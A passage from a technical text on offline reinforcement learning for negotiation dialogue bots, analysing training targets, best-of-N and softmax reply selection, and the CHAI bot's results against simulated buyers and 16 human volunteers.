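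The general method can apply its penalty when updating the policy, when computing the target, or both. CHAI applies it only to the price network. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the general method, a penalty on the values worked slightly better than one on the policy alone. *BRAC+* (2021) treats the two as performing similarly and builds on the policy version because it is simpler. The 2019 paper also found that other measures of difference performed about as well as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that choosing suitable settings, such as the weight of the penalty, mattered more than the choice of measure.

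Price is easy to regulate this way because it is a single number, so a normal distribution is a natural way to model it and the distance between two prices is meaningful. CHAI has no comparable penalty on the text and relies on the fixed language model to regulate it.

### Learning from recorded replies only

Implicit Q-learning does without candidates during training. It adds a second estimate, V(s), for the value of a state, and fits it to the Q-values of recorded replies alone. The fit is deliberately lopsided. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) uses the loss

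L(u) = τ · u² if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) · u² if u < 0

With τ = 0.5, this is ordinary least squares, and V(s) converges to the average value of the recorded replies. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when the recorded reply's value is above V(s) as when it is below, so V(s) ends up higher than the average. The resulting value is called an expectile. The Q-function is then trained on the target r + γV(s′), which has no max and so doesn't require scoring unseen replies.

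Suppose the five scores in the example belong to replies that five recorded sellers gave in much the same situation. The expectile of these scores is 5.9 at τ = 0.5, 6.3 at 0.7, 6.78 at 0.9 and 7.14 at 0.99. Raising τ brings V(s) close to the score of the best recorded reply, much as raising N brings the expected-max value close to the score of the best proposed one. A nonsense string doesn't affect V(s) at any τ, because no recorded seller sent it.

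In dialogue, however, nearly every recorded state beyond the opening lines occurs only once, with a single reply. The expectile, V(s), can exceed that reply's value only to the extent that the network treats similar conversations as interchangeable. If the network memorises each conversation separately, V(s) equals the value of the recorded reply. Gupta, Chow and colleagues (2023) rely on such generalisation in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management*, where they use the method to select among replies from several specialised language models.

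Because states rarely repeat, it is also hard to tell a good reply from a lucky one. In principle, the squared error used to train Q averages over the different answers a reply might draw, and only V favours higher values. But if each reply has only one recorded answer, a seller who happened to meet a generous buyer looks the same as one who bargained well. A high τ favours both, which is a reason to choose a moderate value. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses τ = 0.7, and in tests outside dialogue, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting τ too high reduced the total return by 16.2%.

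Gupta and colleagues also like implicit Q-learning because it takes less computation. The actor-critic methods they compared it with sample new replies from the language model at every update, and generating those replies token by token takes a lot of computation. Implicit Q-learning uses only existing text. It usually ends by retraining the policy to make recorded replies with high values more likely, but a system with a fixed proposer can skip that step and use Q to score candidates directly.

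Skipping it leaves a risk that the system, like Ash, the mental-health chatbot, will send a reply because the network overrated it, although the error no longer spreads to earlier turns.

### Training on logged candidate sets

Human transcripts show only what the seller said. When a bot held the recorded conversations, its operator can also save every reply that the bot could have sent. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, worked out how to learn from such records when the available actions vary from one visit to the next. The target is

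r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ in A′ of Q̄(s′, a′)

where A′ is the set that was actually available at the next turn.

They show with a small example why the set matters. In one state, an agent can stay or go to a second state, and either choice earns 0.5. In the second state, one action is always available but earns nothing, and another earns 1 but is available only with probability p. Both lead back to the first state. An agent that assumes every action is always available keeps going to the second state in the hope of earning 1. If p is 0.3, it earns an average of 0.4 per step, less than the 0.5 it would earn by staying in the first state. A dialogue system makes the same mistake if it steers a conversation toward an excellent reply that its proposer will rarely supply.

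Boutilier and colleagues prove that this kind of Q-learning finds the optimal values under standard conditions. An action's value doesn't depend on what else is available at that turn, so the network can score each candidate separately. The proof requires that the available set depend only on the current state and that learning keep trying every action. A fixed log of conversations fails the second condition, so the guarantee is lost, although the target is still sensible. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) adds that random action sets make the estimates noisier, so techniques that reduce variance matter more.

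Cohen and colleagues applied the method, which they called stochastic-action Q-learning, to about 20,000 conversations between a dozen raters and an earlier version of their bot. Several content providers, which fill templates or quote sources, offered up to 30 candidates for each utterance. The raters scored the unselected candidates as well as the selected ones, which gave about 1.5 million labels for training a supervised model. The Q-function also had to learn about later turns, so it could use only the 150,000 labels on selected candidates, because nobody knows how a user would have answered the others.

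The target has the same form as CHAI's, but the candidates come from a different source. The Google log contains the replies that the bot's providers offered at the time, while Verma and colleagues had to generate afterwards what a GPT-2 seller might have said in place of the human seller. Logged candidates can go out of date if the operator replaces the providers, because the new system may never offer those replies. CHAI's candidates can be generated again with a new language model.

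Gupta and colleagues combine logged candidate sets with implicit Q-learning by computing the expectile over all candidates from their specialised models. V(s) then reflects the replies available to the bot. However, training again relies on scores for replies that were never sent, so an overrated candidate raises the target, though less than under a max when τ is moderate.

### Why searching the whole embedding space overestimates

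Since the network receives replies as vectors, a program could search for the vector with the highest Q-value without using a list of candidates. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) presents such methods for control problems with continuous actions. They can find the maximum exactly for some networks, or approximate it by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the vector in the direction that raises the Q-value most. This makes sense in robot control because a vector of motor forces between two recorded ones is itself a usable action.

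Most points in a sentence-embedding space don't correspond to any sentence a proposer would write. Suppose a reply's embedding is a single number, all real replies lie between 0 and 1, and the network has learnt the rule Q = 4 + 5x from them. The best real reply has a value of 9. A search that can go up to x = 2 returns 14, and this value is used to train the Q-function on the preceding turn, even though no reply the bot could give would achieve it. A more thorough search makes this worse, since it finds higher points outside the range of real replies.

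Cohen and colleagues trained several versions of their bot this way and acknowledge that the method generally overestimates values. When the bot runs, they restrict it to the providers' candidates, but its values were still learned as if it could send imaginary replies. The method is attractive mainly because it doesn't need logged candidate sets, but the versions trained on logged sets mostly did better with real users.

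That comparison may not be a fair test of unrestricted maximisation. The published settings for the best-documented version limit gradient ascent to 25 steps with a step size of one millionth, so the gradient would have to average 40,000 to move a vector by a distance of 1. Unless the program rescales the gradient, the search hardly leaves its starting point, and the target is close to the value of the reply where the search began.

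### Matching the method to the data

The published comparisons give little reason to pick one of these rules for its expected score, and the kind of recordings available is a better guide. Verma and colleagues found only small differences among CHAI's three versions against simulated buyers. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, implicit Q-learning mostly beat methods with stronger regularisation, but a one-step scorer did about as well, so the advantage may not come from planning. It makes sense to train a one-step scorer on the same data before training a Q-function, since the scorer needs no target network, candidates or bootstrapping.

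If an existing bot produced the conversations, its logged candidate sets are the best ones to use for the target, because they contain the replies the system could actually have given. An operator who plans to train a Q-function later should start saving these sets now, because storage is cheap and the old candidates may be impossible to reconstruct once a provider changes.

With human transcripts and a competent language model, the natural starting point is the proposal-sampled target with about five candidates. The candidates should come from the same model that the finished system will use. Generating a few dozen per step and drawing five at a time would keep the protection of a small N without CHAI's fixed pool of five. If a reply contains an important number, such as a price or a delivery date, a separate proposer fitted to the recorded numbers is easier to control than letting the language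 model choose the number.

A conservative penalty is worth adding when the Q-values look inflated. One check is to compare the Q-values of recorded replies near the start of held-out conversations with the returns those conversations went on to earn. The Q-values can reasonably be somewhat higher, because they estimate the return if later replies are better than the recorded ones. But values above the maximum possible return, such as 10 for a seller who can't get more than the list price, are wrong.

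Implicit Q-learning is suitable when generating candidates for every recorded step would take too much computation. It needs recordings in which people handled similar situations differently and got different results. If a company's agents all follow one script, its recordings will have little of this variety, and the expectile will hardly differ from the average.

Developers must choose a setting for each rule: N, α, τ or the weight on the divergence. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* tunes its settings by running the policies in a simulator, and describes evaluation without one as an open problem. A dialogue team without a trustworthy simulated partner faces this problem. This favours N over the other settings, because a developer can read the five candidates at a sample of turns and judge whether the highest-scored one deserves to rank first.

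## Choosing one reply from the scored candidates

Once CHAI has scored its 25 actions, each a sentence paired with a price, it has to choose one to send. The simplest way is greedy selection, which sends the action with the highest Q-value. Verma and colleagues found that this gave behaviour with low diversity, so they used softmax selection instead. The bot draws each action a with probability

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′))

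where the sum runs over the 25 actions.

### What softmax selection does

The probabilities depend on the number of candidates as well as the gaps between their Q-values. With three candidates at 8, 7 and 2, the bot sends the best one about 73% of the time. With one candidate at 8 and 24 others at 7, it sends the best one only about 10% of the time, because the smaller probabilities of the other 24 add up. The best of 25 candidates would have to score 5.4 points above all the others to be sent 90% of the time. A point on CHAI's scale is a tenth of the list price, so that lead is worth more than half the list price.

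As a result, the bot often asks for less than the buyer would pay. Suppose it last asked for the full list price, its five price draws are 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of that price, and the buyer would accept any of them. With accurate Q-values, greedy selection gets 95%, random selection averages 85%, and CHAI's softmax averages 89.5%, so softmax gains less than half as much over random selection as greedy selection does. Softmax is much better at avoiding lost sales. Asking for 90% with a 30% risk of rejection has an expected reward of only 0.3, and softmax is about 2,200 times as likely to choose a safe sale at 80%.

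The scale of the reward therefore controls how randomly the bot chooses. If Verma and colleagues had used the price as a plain fraction and −2 for a rejection, the actions would have kept their ranking, but the best action's one-point lead in the 25-action example would have shrunk to 0.1. The bot would then have sent that action 4.4% of the time, compared with 4% if it picked at random. Adding candidates also makes the best action less likely to be sent. With 25 more actions scored 7 in the original example, its chance falls from 10% to 5%.

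The usual solution is to add a temperature. Gupta and colleagues make the probability of each reply proportional to exp(β · Q). They call β the policy temperature, although a larger β makes the choice greedier, whereas a higher temperature usually makes it more random. CHAI's rule is equivalent to β = 1. With β = 5, the bot would send the best action in the 25-action example 86% of the time, and its average price in the bargaining example would be 94.6%.

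Softmax also counts every copy of a reply separately. If GPT-2 writes the same greeting three times, that greeting gets three times the weight it would get from one copy. As the number of samples grows, the probability of sending a reply approaches the language model's probability for it multiplied by exp(β · Q), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Softmax selection therefore keeps some of the language model's preference for common replies, however many candidates the model generates.

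### Why the highest score is usually too high

Picking the highest-scoring reply favours overrated replies, just as it does in the training targets. The chosen reply therefore tends to be worth less than its score, even if the Q-function is right on average.

If all candidates are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the top score overstates the true value by an average of 1.16 standard deviations with 5 candidates, 1.97 with 25 and 2.25 with 50. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) standard deviations for N candidates, so the overstatement grows slowly as candidates are added.

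The overstatement costs nothing in that case, because every candidate is as good as any other. In practice, some are better. If the true values have standard deviation σᵥ and the errors σₑ, the chosen reply is better than the average candidate by

M · σᵥ² / √(σᵥ² + σₑ²)

and its score overstates its value by

M · σₑ² / √(σᵥ² + σₑ²).

If a Q-function scores 25 candidates and its errors vary as much as their true values, the highest-scoring reply is on average 1.39 standard deviations better than the average candidate, and its score overestimates its value by the same amount. A perfect scorer would gain 1.97 standard deviations, so the errors reduce the possible gain by 29%. These figures assume that values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the errors average zero.

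The table shows this in reward points for greedy selection. The average candidate is worth 6, and the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The last column also assumes that one reply in a hundred is worthless and that the Q-function always ranks such a reply first.

| Candidates | Value with perfect scores | Value with noisy scores | Score of the chosen reply, noisy scores | Value with noisy scores and the fault |
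|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.94 |
| 5 | 7.16 | 6.82 | 7.64 | 6.49 |
| 25 | 7.97 | 7.39 | 8.78 | 5.75 |
| 50 | 8.25 | 7.59 | 9.18 | 4.59 |

Independent normal noise makes extra candidates less useful but never harmful. With the systematic fault, extra candidates can do harm. The best number is then about six, and a bot that chooses among 25 does worse than one that sends the first reply it generates.

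Heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors that are occasionally enormous, have a similar effect. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that harm is possible even with normal scores if bad answers have more widely spread scores than good ones. Their theory covers problems with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, but sensible and poor replies can stand in for these. With a few candidates, the higher average score of the sensible replies decides the outcome. With many, the highest score comes from whichever group has the wider spread. Yano and colleagues estimate the crossover at

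n* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) )

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the good answers' scores, and μ₂ and σ₂ those of the bad ones.

If sensible replies score 7 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and poor ones score 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula estimates that the two groups' average top scores meet at about 7 replies in each group. If the poor replies' standard deviation is 1.0 instead, the estimate is about 3,000. A developer would therefore have to know the spread of the scores very accurately to use the formula. It is also only a large-sample approximation, as Yano and colleagues acknowledge. In the first case, the average top scores meet at about 27 replies in each group, not 7.

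The errors in CHAI's scores are correlated because its 25 actions combine only five sentences with five prices. If all the error came from the sentences, the top score would overstate the value by 1.16 standard deviations, as with five candidates. If the error variance were split equally between sentence and price, the overstatement would be 1.64 standard deviations. Both are smaller than the overstatement from 25 independent errors, but 25 actions built this way also offer less real choice than 25 separate replies.

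Shared errors have a worse effect under softmax selection. Suppose all 25 actions are equally good, but the Q-function overrates one sentence by two points. All five versions of that sentence get the inflated score, and the bot sends one of them 65% of the time instead of 20%. An error in scoring prices also recurs from turn to turn. If the Q-function overrates high prices in general, drawing more prices gives the bot a higher one to choose.

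### What the theory of best-of-N selection adds

Researchers who study language models call greedy selection among N samples best-of-N sampling. They usually study it with a reward model as the scorer and only one reply to choose. Their results also apply to a single turn of a dialogue if the Q-function is treated as the scorer and the reply's actual long-term value as the true reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a larger N makes it more likely that the samples include a strong reply, but also more likely that they include one that scores well because of the scorer's mistakes.

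Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much a system can lose this way. They measure the scorer's error ε as a root mean square over the replies the language model usually writes. They define a coverage coefficient C as how much more often an ideal policy sends its replies than the language model writes them. If the ideal policy always sends a reply the model writes once in a hundred tries, C is 100.

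The average error can be small even when the error on such a rare reply is large. With ε = 0.5, the scorer could be wrong by 5 points on a reply that makes up 1% of the output, since 0.01 × 5² equals 0.5². Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any selection method loses at least a quarter of √(C · ε²) compared with the ideal policy, or 1.25 points here. Drawing more candidates can't remove this loss, because the scores don't contain the information needed to avoid it.

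For best-of-N, their upper bound on the loss is, apart from a constant factor,

R · C · ln(R/ε) / N + ε · √N

where R is the largest possible reward. The first part falls as N grows, because good replies are more likely to be among the candidates. The second part rises, because selection concentrates on replies that the scorer may have misjudged. Even with the best choice of N, the bound shrinks only in proportion to ε to the power 2/3. Cutting the scorer's error to an eighth therefore cuts the bound to about a quarter, whereas an ideal method would cut it to an eighth. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N really does this badly. It comes close to the ideal if there is a limit on how much more often the ideal policy sends any single reply than the language model does.

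Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each candidate the weight

w = max(0, (score − λ) / c)

and sets the cutoff λ so that the average weight is 1. A larger c makes the method more cautious. The program then draws replies from the language model and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With the five candidates from the previous section, which scored 5.1, 6.3, 4.0, 7.2 and 6.9, and c = 1, the cutoff is 5.13. The method sends the reply at 7.2 about 41% of the time and never sends the two lowest. CHAI's softmax would send the top reply 43% of the time, so the two rules look alike on ordinary scores. They differ on extreme ones, because softmax probabilities grow exponentially with the score and these weights grow in a straight line.

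Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a simpler rule, in which the system keeps a fixed top fraction of the candidates and picks one of them at random. To compare the rules, suppose again that 1% of the proposer's output is a nonsense string with a score of 15 and a true value of 0, and the rest is split equally among the five sensible replies, all correctly scored.

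| Selection rule | Chance of sending the nonsense | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| First reply, no scoring | 1% | 5.84 |
| Greedy, 5 candidates | 5% | 6.70 |
| Greedy, unlimited candidates | 100% | 0 |
| Softmax with β = 1, unlimited candidates | 98% | 0.12 |
| InferenceTimePessimism with c = 1, unlimited candidates | 10% | 6.22 |
| Random pick from the top fifth, unlimited candidates | 5% | 6.84 |

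Softmax selection barely protects against an error this large. Picking from the top fifth works well, but it is only slightly better than greedy selection with five candidates, which needs far less computation. The cautious rules are more useful to a team that wants to draw many candidates without tuning the number.

For milder errors, softmax selection can help. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that it can reduce the damage from a poor reward model, compared with greedy selection. This justifies CHAI's rule on grounds other than diversity, though Verma and colleagues did not make that argument. Huang and colleagues, however, point out that with many samples, softmax selection approaches a distribution that can miss the best guarantee whatever the temperature.

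Huang and colleagues tested their pessimistic method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with 8,192 candidates per question. The quality of the scorer mattered more than the selection rule. On a set of school mathematics problems, with a small Microsoft language model proposing the answers, best-of-N with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method left it about the same. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant either. These tests are weak evidence about which rule a negotiating bot should use, because the answers were either right or wrong and there were hundreds of times as many candidates as in CHAI.

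Sriraman and Block also dispute that best-of-N is fundamentally inferior. They measure its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the chosen reply to an ordinary one, and prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal by that measure. If N is too large, it still picks replies that the scorer overrates. Win rate suits open conversation, where people can say which reply they prefer but not by how many points. It is less suitable for negotiation because it counts a lost sale the same as a slightly worse phrasing. For a seller with a penalty of 20 for a rejection, the average reward that Huang and colleagues study is more relevant.

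None of these bounds is precise enough to set N for a dialogue system. Sriraman and Block's bound on the lost win rate is roughly N times the share of pairs the scorer puts in the wrong order. That share is 25% in the earlier example with noisy scores, so the bound exceeds 100% once N reaches 5. Yet selecting among 50 candidates still helps in that example, because the bounds describe the worst case and ordinary noise does much less harm.

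### When the good reply is not among the candidates

The scorer can only choose among replies that the language model has proposed. If the model writes a certain reply with probability p, that reply appears at least once among N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A reply with p = 0.05 has only a 23% chance of being among CHAI's five sentences. With p = 0.01, a 90% chance would take 229 sentences. Pairing each sentence with more prices increases the number of actions but does not raise these probabilities.

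The candidates also limit which prices CHAI can offer. At least one of its five sampled prices is within 2% of the previous offer in only 29% of turns, so a seller that should hold firm often can't. Formal moves depend on GPT-2 too, since the bot can accept an offer only if one of the five generated sentences is "accept". A developer who sees the bot turn down a good deal may therefore blame the Q-function when "accept" wasn't among the candidates.

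A developer can tell these failures apart by logging all the candidates and asking a person to pick the best one. If the person picks a good reply where the bot picked a bad one, the scorer or the selection rule is at fault. If even the person's pick is bad, the proposer needs to be improved.

### Setting up the selection step

The best number of candidates, N, is easier to measure than to derive. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per question once, then drew smaller sets from them to see how accuracy changed with N. A dialogue team can do the same on a smaller scale by generating 100 replies for each of several dozen recorded turns and asking people to judge the reply the system would choose from 5, 10, 25 and all 100 of them. The choices from the full 100 are worth reading even if the final system will use five, because they show most clearly which faults the Q-function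 scores highly. If quality falls as N grows, the team should fix those faults or keep N small.

Yano and colleagues suggest a check that needs no human judges. They fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores, treat the curve with the higher mean as the good answers, and stop sampling early if the other curve is wide enough that it would eventually produce the highest score. Two curves have five parameters, too many to estimate reliably from CHAI's 25 related scores. The check is better suited to the 100 replies per turn from a test like the one above. It also assumes that good replies score higher on average, which a developer may doubt.

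Candidates should differ in what they do, for example by holding the price, conceding a little, asking a question or accepting. Gupta and colleagues achieve some of this by drawing five replies from each of ten language models with different intents. With a single model, a developer can add the essential moves by rule. A negotiating bot should always be able to repeat its last price or accept the current offer. Removing near-duplicates before scoring prevents a reply from being more likely to be chosen under softmax just because it appears several times, and it makes room for other replies. Greater variety also brings in unusual replies, which are more likely to be out of distribution.

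Randomness in the selection rule is a poor substitute for varied candidates, because it adds variety by sending lower-scoring replies. If the aim is only to avoid sounding repetitive, the bot can choose at random among replies whose scores are within a small margin of the top, say 0.2 points on CHAI's scale, or 2% of the list price. The developer should set that margin, or the softmax temperature, in units of reward. Rescaling the scores within each candidate set to a standard spread instead would magnify trivial differences when all the candidates are about equally good.

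Averaging several Q-functions reduces the part of the error that differs between them. In the example with 25 candidates and equal variation in values and errors, averaging five networks with independent errors would raise the gain from 1.39 to 1.79 standard deviations. But networks trained on the same few thousand conversations share many errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. A more cautious version penalises replies with uncertain values by subtracting a multiple of the spread of the networks' scores from the average score. This doesn't correct an error that all the networks make, such as overrating high prices.

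The available evidence on ensembles in dialogue is not encouraging. Gupta and colleagues tested a method that takes the lowest Q-value from an ensemble, and it was among their weaker methods, possibly because it was too conservative. The method also used the ensemble during training, so the result doesn't show whether an ensemble would help if used only to choose replies.

Finally, the system needs a fallback for when every score is low. A fixed threshold is risky because the chosen reply's score is biased upward. In the first table, the reply chosen from 25 has an average score of 8.78 but is worth only 7.39 even without the fault. The developer should therefore set the threshold by comparing the scores of chosen replies with how their conversations ended. Low scores may also reflect the conversation rather than the candidates. If a buyer can't pay more than half the list price, every accurate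 estimate will be low, and replacing the reply won't help. Comparing the top score with the score of a standard safe reply at the same point in the conversation is better than using a fixed threshold.

If the candidates fail that test, the bot can draw a second batch. If those fail too, it can send the safe reply or hand the conversation to a person. When InferenceTimePessimism accepts none of its samples, it sends a fresh one from the language model regardless of its score. That is reasonable when the model's ordinary replies are acceptable. For a seller like CHAI, repeating the last price would be safer, given GPT-2's $2,200 offer for the duplex.

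## Results in negotiation and persuasion

Verma and colleagues compared CHAI with two earlier families of negotiating bots and with GPT-2 on its own. All the systems sold items to five programs that played the buyer, and three, including CHAI, also bargained with 16 people. CHAI ranked at or near the top in both tests, but part of its lead came from the choice of rivals and buyers.

### The earlier bots

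Lewis and colleagues built their bot for a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both score zero unless they report the same split. The bot uses a recurrent network trained on 5,808 dialogues between people to write both players' lines. To estimate what each candidate reply will earn, it simulates the rest of the conversation. It multiplies each simulated score by the probability the network assigns to the final split, to account for the risk that the players report different splits.

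The researchers tested this planning step with two networks, one trained only to imitate people and the other also trained with reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the first. The first network was the simulated partner in the tests.

| Version | Score with simulated partner | Deals with simulated partner | Score with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
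| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The version that scored highest with the simulated partner did slightly worse with people than plain imitation and closed the fewest deals. Planning helped with both kinds of partner, but reinforcement learning helped only with the simulated partner it had trained against. Verma and colleagues compared CHAI with Craigslist versions of the first two networks. They don't mention the planning step, which had worked best with people.

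The bots built by He and colleagues have three parts. A parser uses keyword rules to reduce each message to a dialogue act, which consists of an intent and sometimes a price. A manager, which is a recurrent network, produces the next act. A generator then retrieves a sentence used at a similar point in the training dialogues and fills in the price. The bots do not use a Q-function to compare finished replies.

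He et al. trained the manager with three different rewards, producing a utility agent rewarded for a good price, a fairness agent rewarded for a small difference between the two sides' gains, and a length agent rewarded for the number of messages. A fourth bot, the hybrid, predicts the intent with a learned model but uses a rule to set the price halfway between the two sides' offers. In tests with people, the hybrid scored 3.6 out of 5 for reasonable human behaviour, the best of the nine bots. People scored 4.3, and the three reward-trained agents scored between 2.8 and 3.0.

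### Selling to five simulated buyers

Verma and colleagues used these four bots as buyers. They added a "stingy" hybrid that moves only a quarter of the way toward the seller's price. If the seller asks for $100 and the buyer has offered $60, the ordinary hybrid offers $80 and the stingy one $70.

Each seller had 200 negotiations with each buyer. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a sale, followed by average revenue as a fraction of the list price, counting failed negotiations as zero.

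| Seller | Hybrid buyer | Stingy buyer | Utility buyer | Fairness buyer | Length buyer | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI-prop | 61.5%, 0.48 | 57.5%, 0.39 | 99%, 0.70 | 99%, 0.90 | 92.5%, 0.79 | 81.9%, 0.65 |
| CHAI-CQL | 74%, 0.51 | 77.5%, 0.49 | 98%, 0.70 | 99.5%, 0.87 | 94.5%, 0.79 | 88.7%, 0.67 |
| CHAI-BRAC | 62%, 0.52 | 47%, 0.38 | 99%, 0.71 | 100%, 0.85 | 91%, 0.76 | 79.8%, 0.65 |
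| GPT-2 alone | 48.5%, 0.29 | 51.5%, 0.27 | 20.5%, 0.14 | 25.5%, 0.19 | 18.5%, 0.14 | 32.9%, 0.21 |
| Utility agent | 1%, 0.01 | 0%, 0.00 | 11%, 0.07 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 | 42.4%, 0.42 |
| Fairness agent | 84%, 0.70 | 80%, 0.59 | 100%, 0.72 | 0%, 0.00 | 100%, 0.70 | 72.8%, 0.54 |
| Length agent | 53%, 0.46 | 49%, 0.37 | 100%, 0.72 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 0.78 | 80.4%, 0.66 |
| Word-level network, reinforcement learning | 83.5%, 0.17 | 83%, 0.19 | 64.5%, 0.46 | 88%, 0.26 | 71.5%, 0.31 | 78.1%, 0.28 |
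| Word-level network, imitation | 38.5%, 0.17 | 46.5%, 0.21 | 18%, 0.13 | 60%, 0.48 | 53%, 0.42 | 43.2%, 0.28 |

CHAI-CQL closed the most sales and had the highest average revenue. The best retrieval agent, which was rewarded for length, closed fewer sales but earned almost as much because it sold at about 83% of the list price, compared with 76% for CHAI-CQL. Verma and colleagues found that the difference in closing rates was statistically significant (p below 2 × 10⁻⁹) but the difference in revenue was not (p = 0.946). The word-level network trained by reinforcement learning closed nearly as many sales as the length-rewarded agent, but at an average of 36% of the list price.

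The significant difference in sales closed comes entirely from two of the five buyers. CHAI-CQL closed 21 percentage points more sales than the length agent with the hybrid buyer and 28.5 points more with the stingy one. With each of the other three, the length agent closed slightly more. The hybrid and stingy buyers differ only in how fast they concede, so CHAI-CQL's lead depends on one buyer design. The p-value doesn't reflect this because it was calculated as if each seller's 1,000 negotiations were independent trials.

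CHAI's three variants earned similar revenue, and Verma and colleagues describe them as very comparable. But CHAI-CQL's sale rate was 8.9 percentage points higher than CHAI-BRAC's, a wider gap than its lead over the length agent. If every failed negotiation is scored as −20, as a rejection is in CHAI's own reward, the average scores are 4.5 for CHAI-CQL, 2.9 for CHAI-prop and 2.4 for CHAI-BRAC. The conservative penalty may therefore have helped, although the gap could also come from a lucky training run.

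### What the overall averages conceal

The fairness agent's overall average is low because it never closed a sale with a copy of itself. As a seller, this agent tends to wait for the buyer to name a price, as He and colleagues noticed, so perhaps both copies waited. The agent did not bargain hard as a buyer, and paid the full list price in all 400 of its negotiations with the utility and length agents.

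Over the other four buyers, the fairness agent closed 91% of sales with revenue of 0.68, while CHAI-CQL closed 86% with revenue of 0.62. Both differences are too large to be due to chance if the negotiations were independent. The fairness agent also scored higher on CHAI's own reward, 5.0 to 3.4. There is a good reason to leave out the buyer that was a copy of the fairness agent, since CHAI never had to face a copy of itself, although dropping a buyer after seeing the results can be a way to favor one agent. The same correction doesn't help the length agent. Without its own copy among the buyers, it closed 75.5% of sales to CHAI-CQL's 87.3%, and both had revenue of 0.64.

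Against each of the five buyers, at least one retrieval agent earned more than the best CHAI variant. The largest gap was with the length buyer, which paid the utility agent the full list price and CHAI at most 79% of it. But CHAI's revenue was steadier across buyers, which matters to a seller who doesn't know the type of buyer in advance and so can't choose the best agent for it. CHAI-CQL's worst average revenue was 0.49, compared with 0.37 for the length agent and zero for the other two. CHAI also needed less manual work, because nobody had to define its dialogue acts or write rules to detect them, though its price range and response types were still specific to the task.

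CHAI might have done better against the hybrid buyer with a different reward. In the separate reward test, the version with the larger rejection penalty earned 0.68, close to the fairness agent's 0.70.

### What GPT-2 alone leaves unmeasured

GPT-2 alone closed 32.9% of sales and earned revenue of 0.21, about a third of CHAI's. Verma and colleagues included this baseline to test whether CHAI's success comes from GPT-2 or from offline reinforcement learning. But CHAI also has a price rule that excludes any offer below 70% of the previous one. When GPT-2 alone offered the duplex for $2,200, that rule would probably have kept CHAI at $2,377 or more, whatever its Q-function had learned.

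The evaluation doesn't compare CHAI with a bot that generates the same 25 candidates and sends one at random. That comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from the price rule and how much from the Q-function. The results show that the whole system bargains better than GPT-2, but they don't measure the value of choosing replies by Q-value. The test would have been easy to run, since it needs only CHAI's code with the scores switched off.

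### Simulated buyers and real ones

Verma and colleagues chose these buyers partly because people had judged them human-like. That description fits the hybrid better than the three reward-trained agents, whose ratings were well below those for people. All five also depend on the same keyword parser, which reduces a message to little more than an intent and a price, so a clear and friendly answer about a bike's condition hardly helps CHAI. The test mostly measures how well a seller chooses prices and when to close the deal.

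The retrieval agents offer a rough check on the simulation because He and colleagues had already tested them with people. The length agent reached agreement in 40% of those conversations, half its rate with the simulated buyers. The utility agent reached agreement in 22% of conversations with people and 42.4% in simulation, and the fairness agent in 68% and 72.8%. The bots played both buyer and seller in the earlier study, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the length agent did best of the three in simulation but not with people. There is no reason to assume that CHAI's 88.7% in simulation would carry over to people any better.

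The hybrid reached agreement in 75% of its conversations with people and got better prices than the imitation-trained bots. It would have been a strong comparison as a seller, but the CHAI tests used it only as a buyer.

### Sixteen people bargain with the bots

For the human study, Verma and colleagues recruited 16 unpaid volunteers, ten men and six women, with an average age of 24. After a practice conversation with the retrieval agent, each person negotiated twice with each of three bots, in random order, over items from the test set, for a total of 32 conversations per bot. They then rated each bot from 1 to 5.

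| Rating | CHAI-prop | GPT-2 alone | Utility agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.31 | 4.06 | 3.56 |
| Coherence | 3.91 | 2.66 | 2.47 |
| Staying on topic | 4.16 | 3.63 | 3.09 |
| Human-likeness | 3.47 | 2.50 | 2.13 |
| Total out of 20 | 15.84 | 12.84 | 11.25 |

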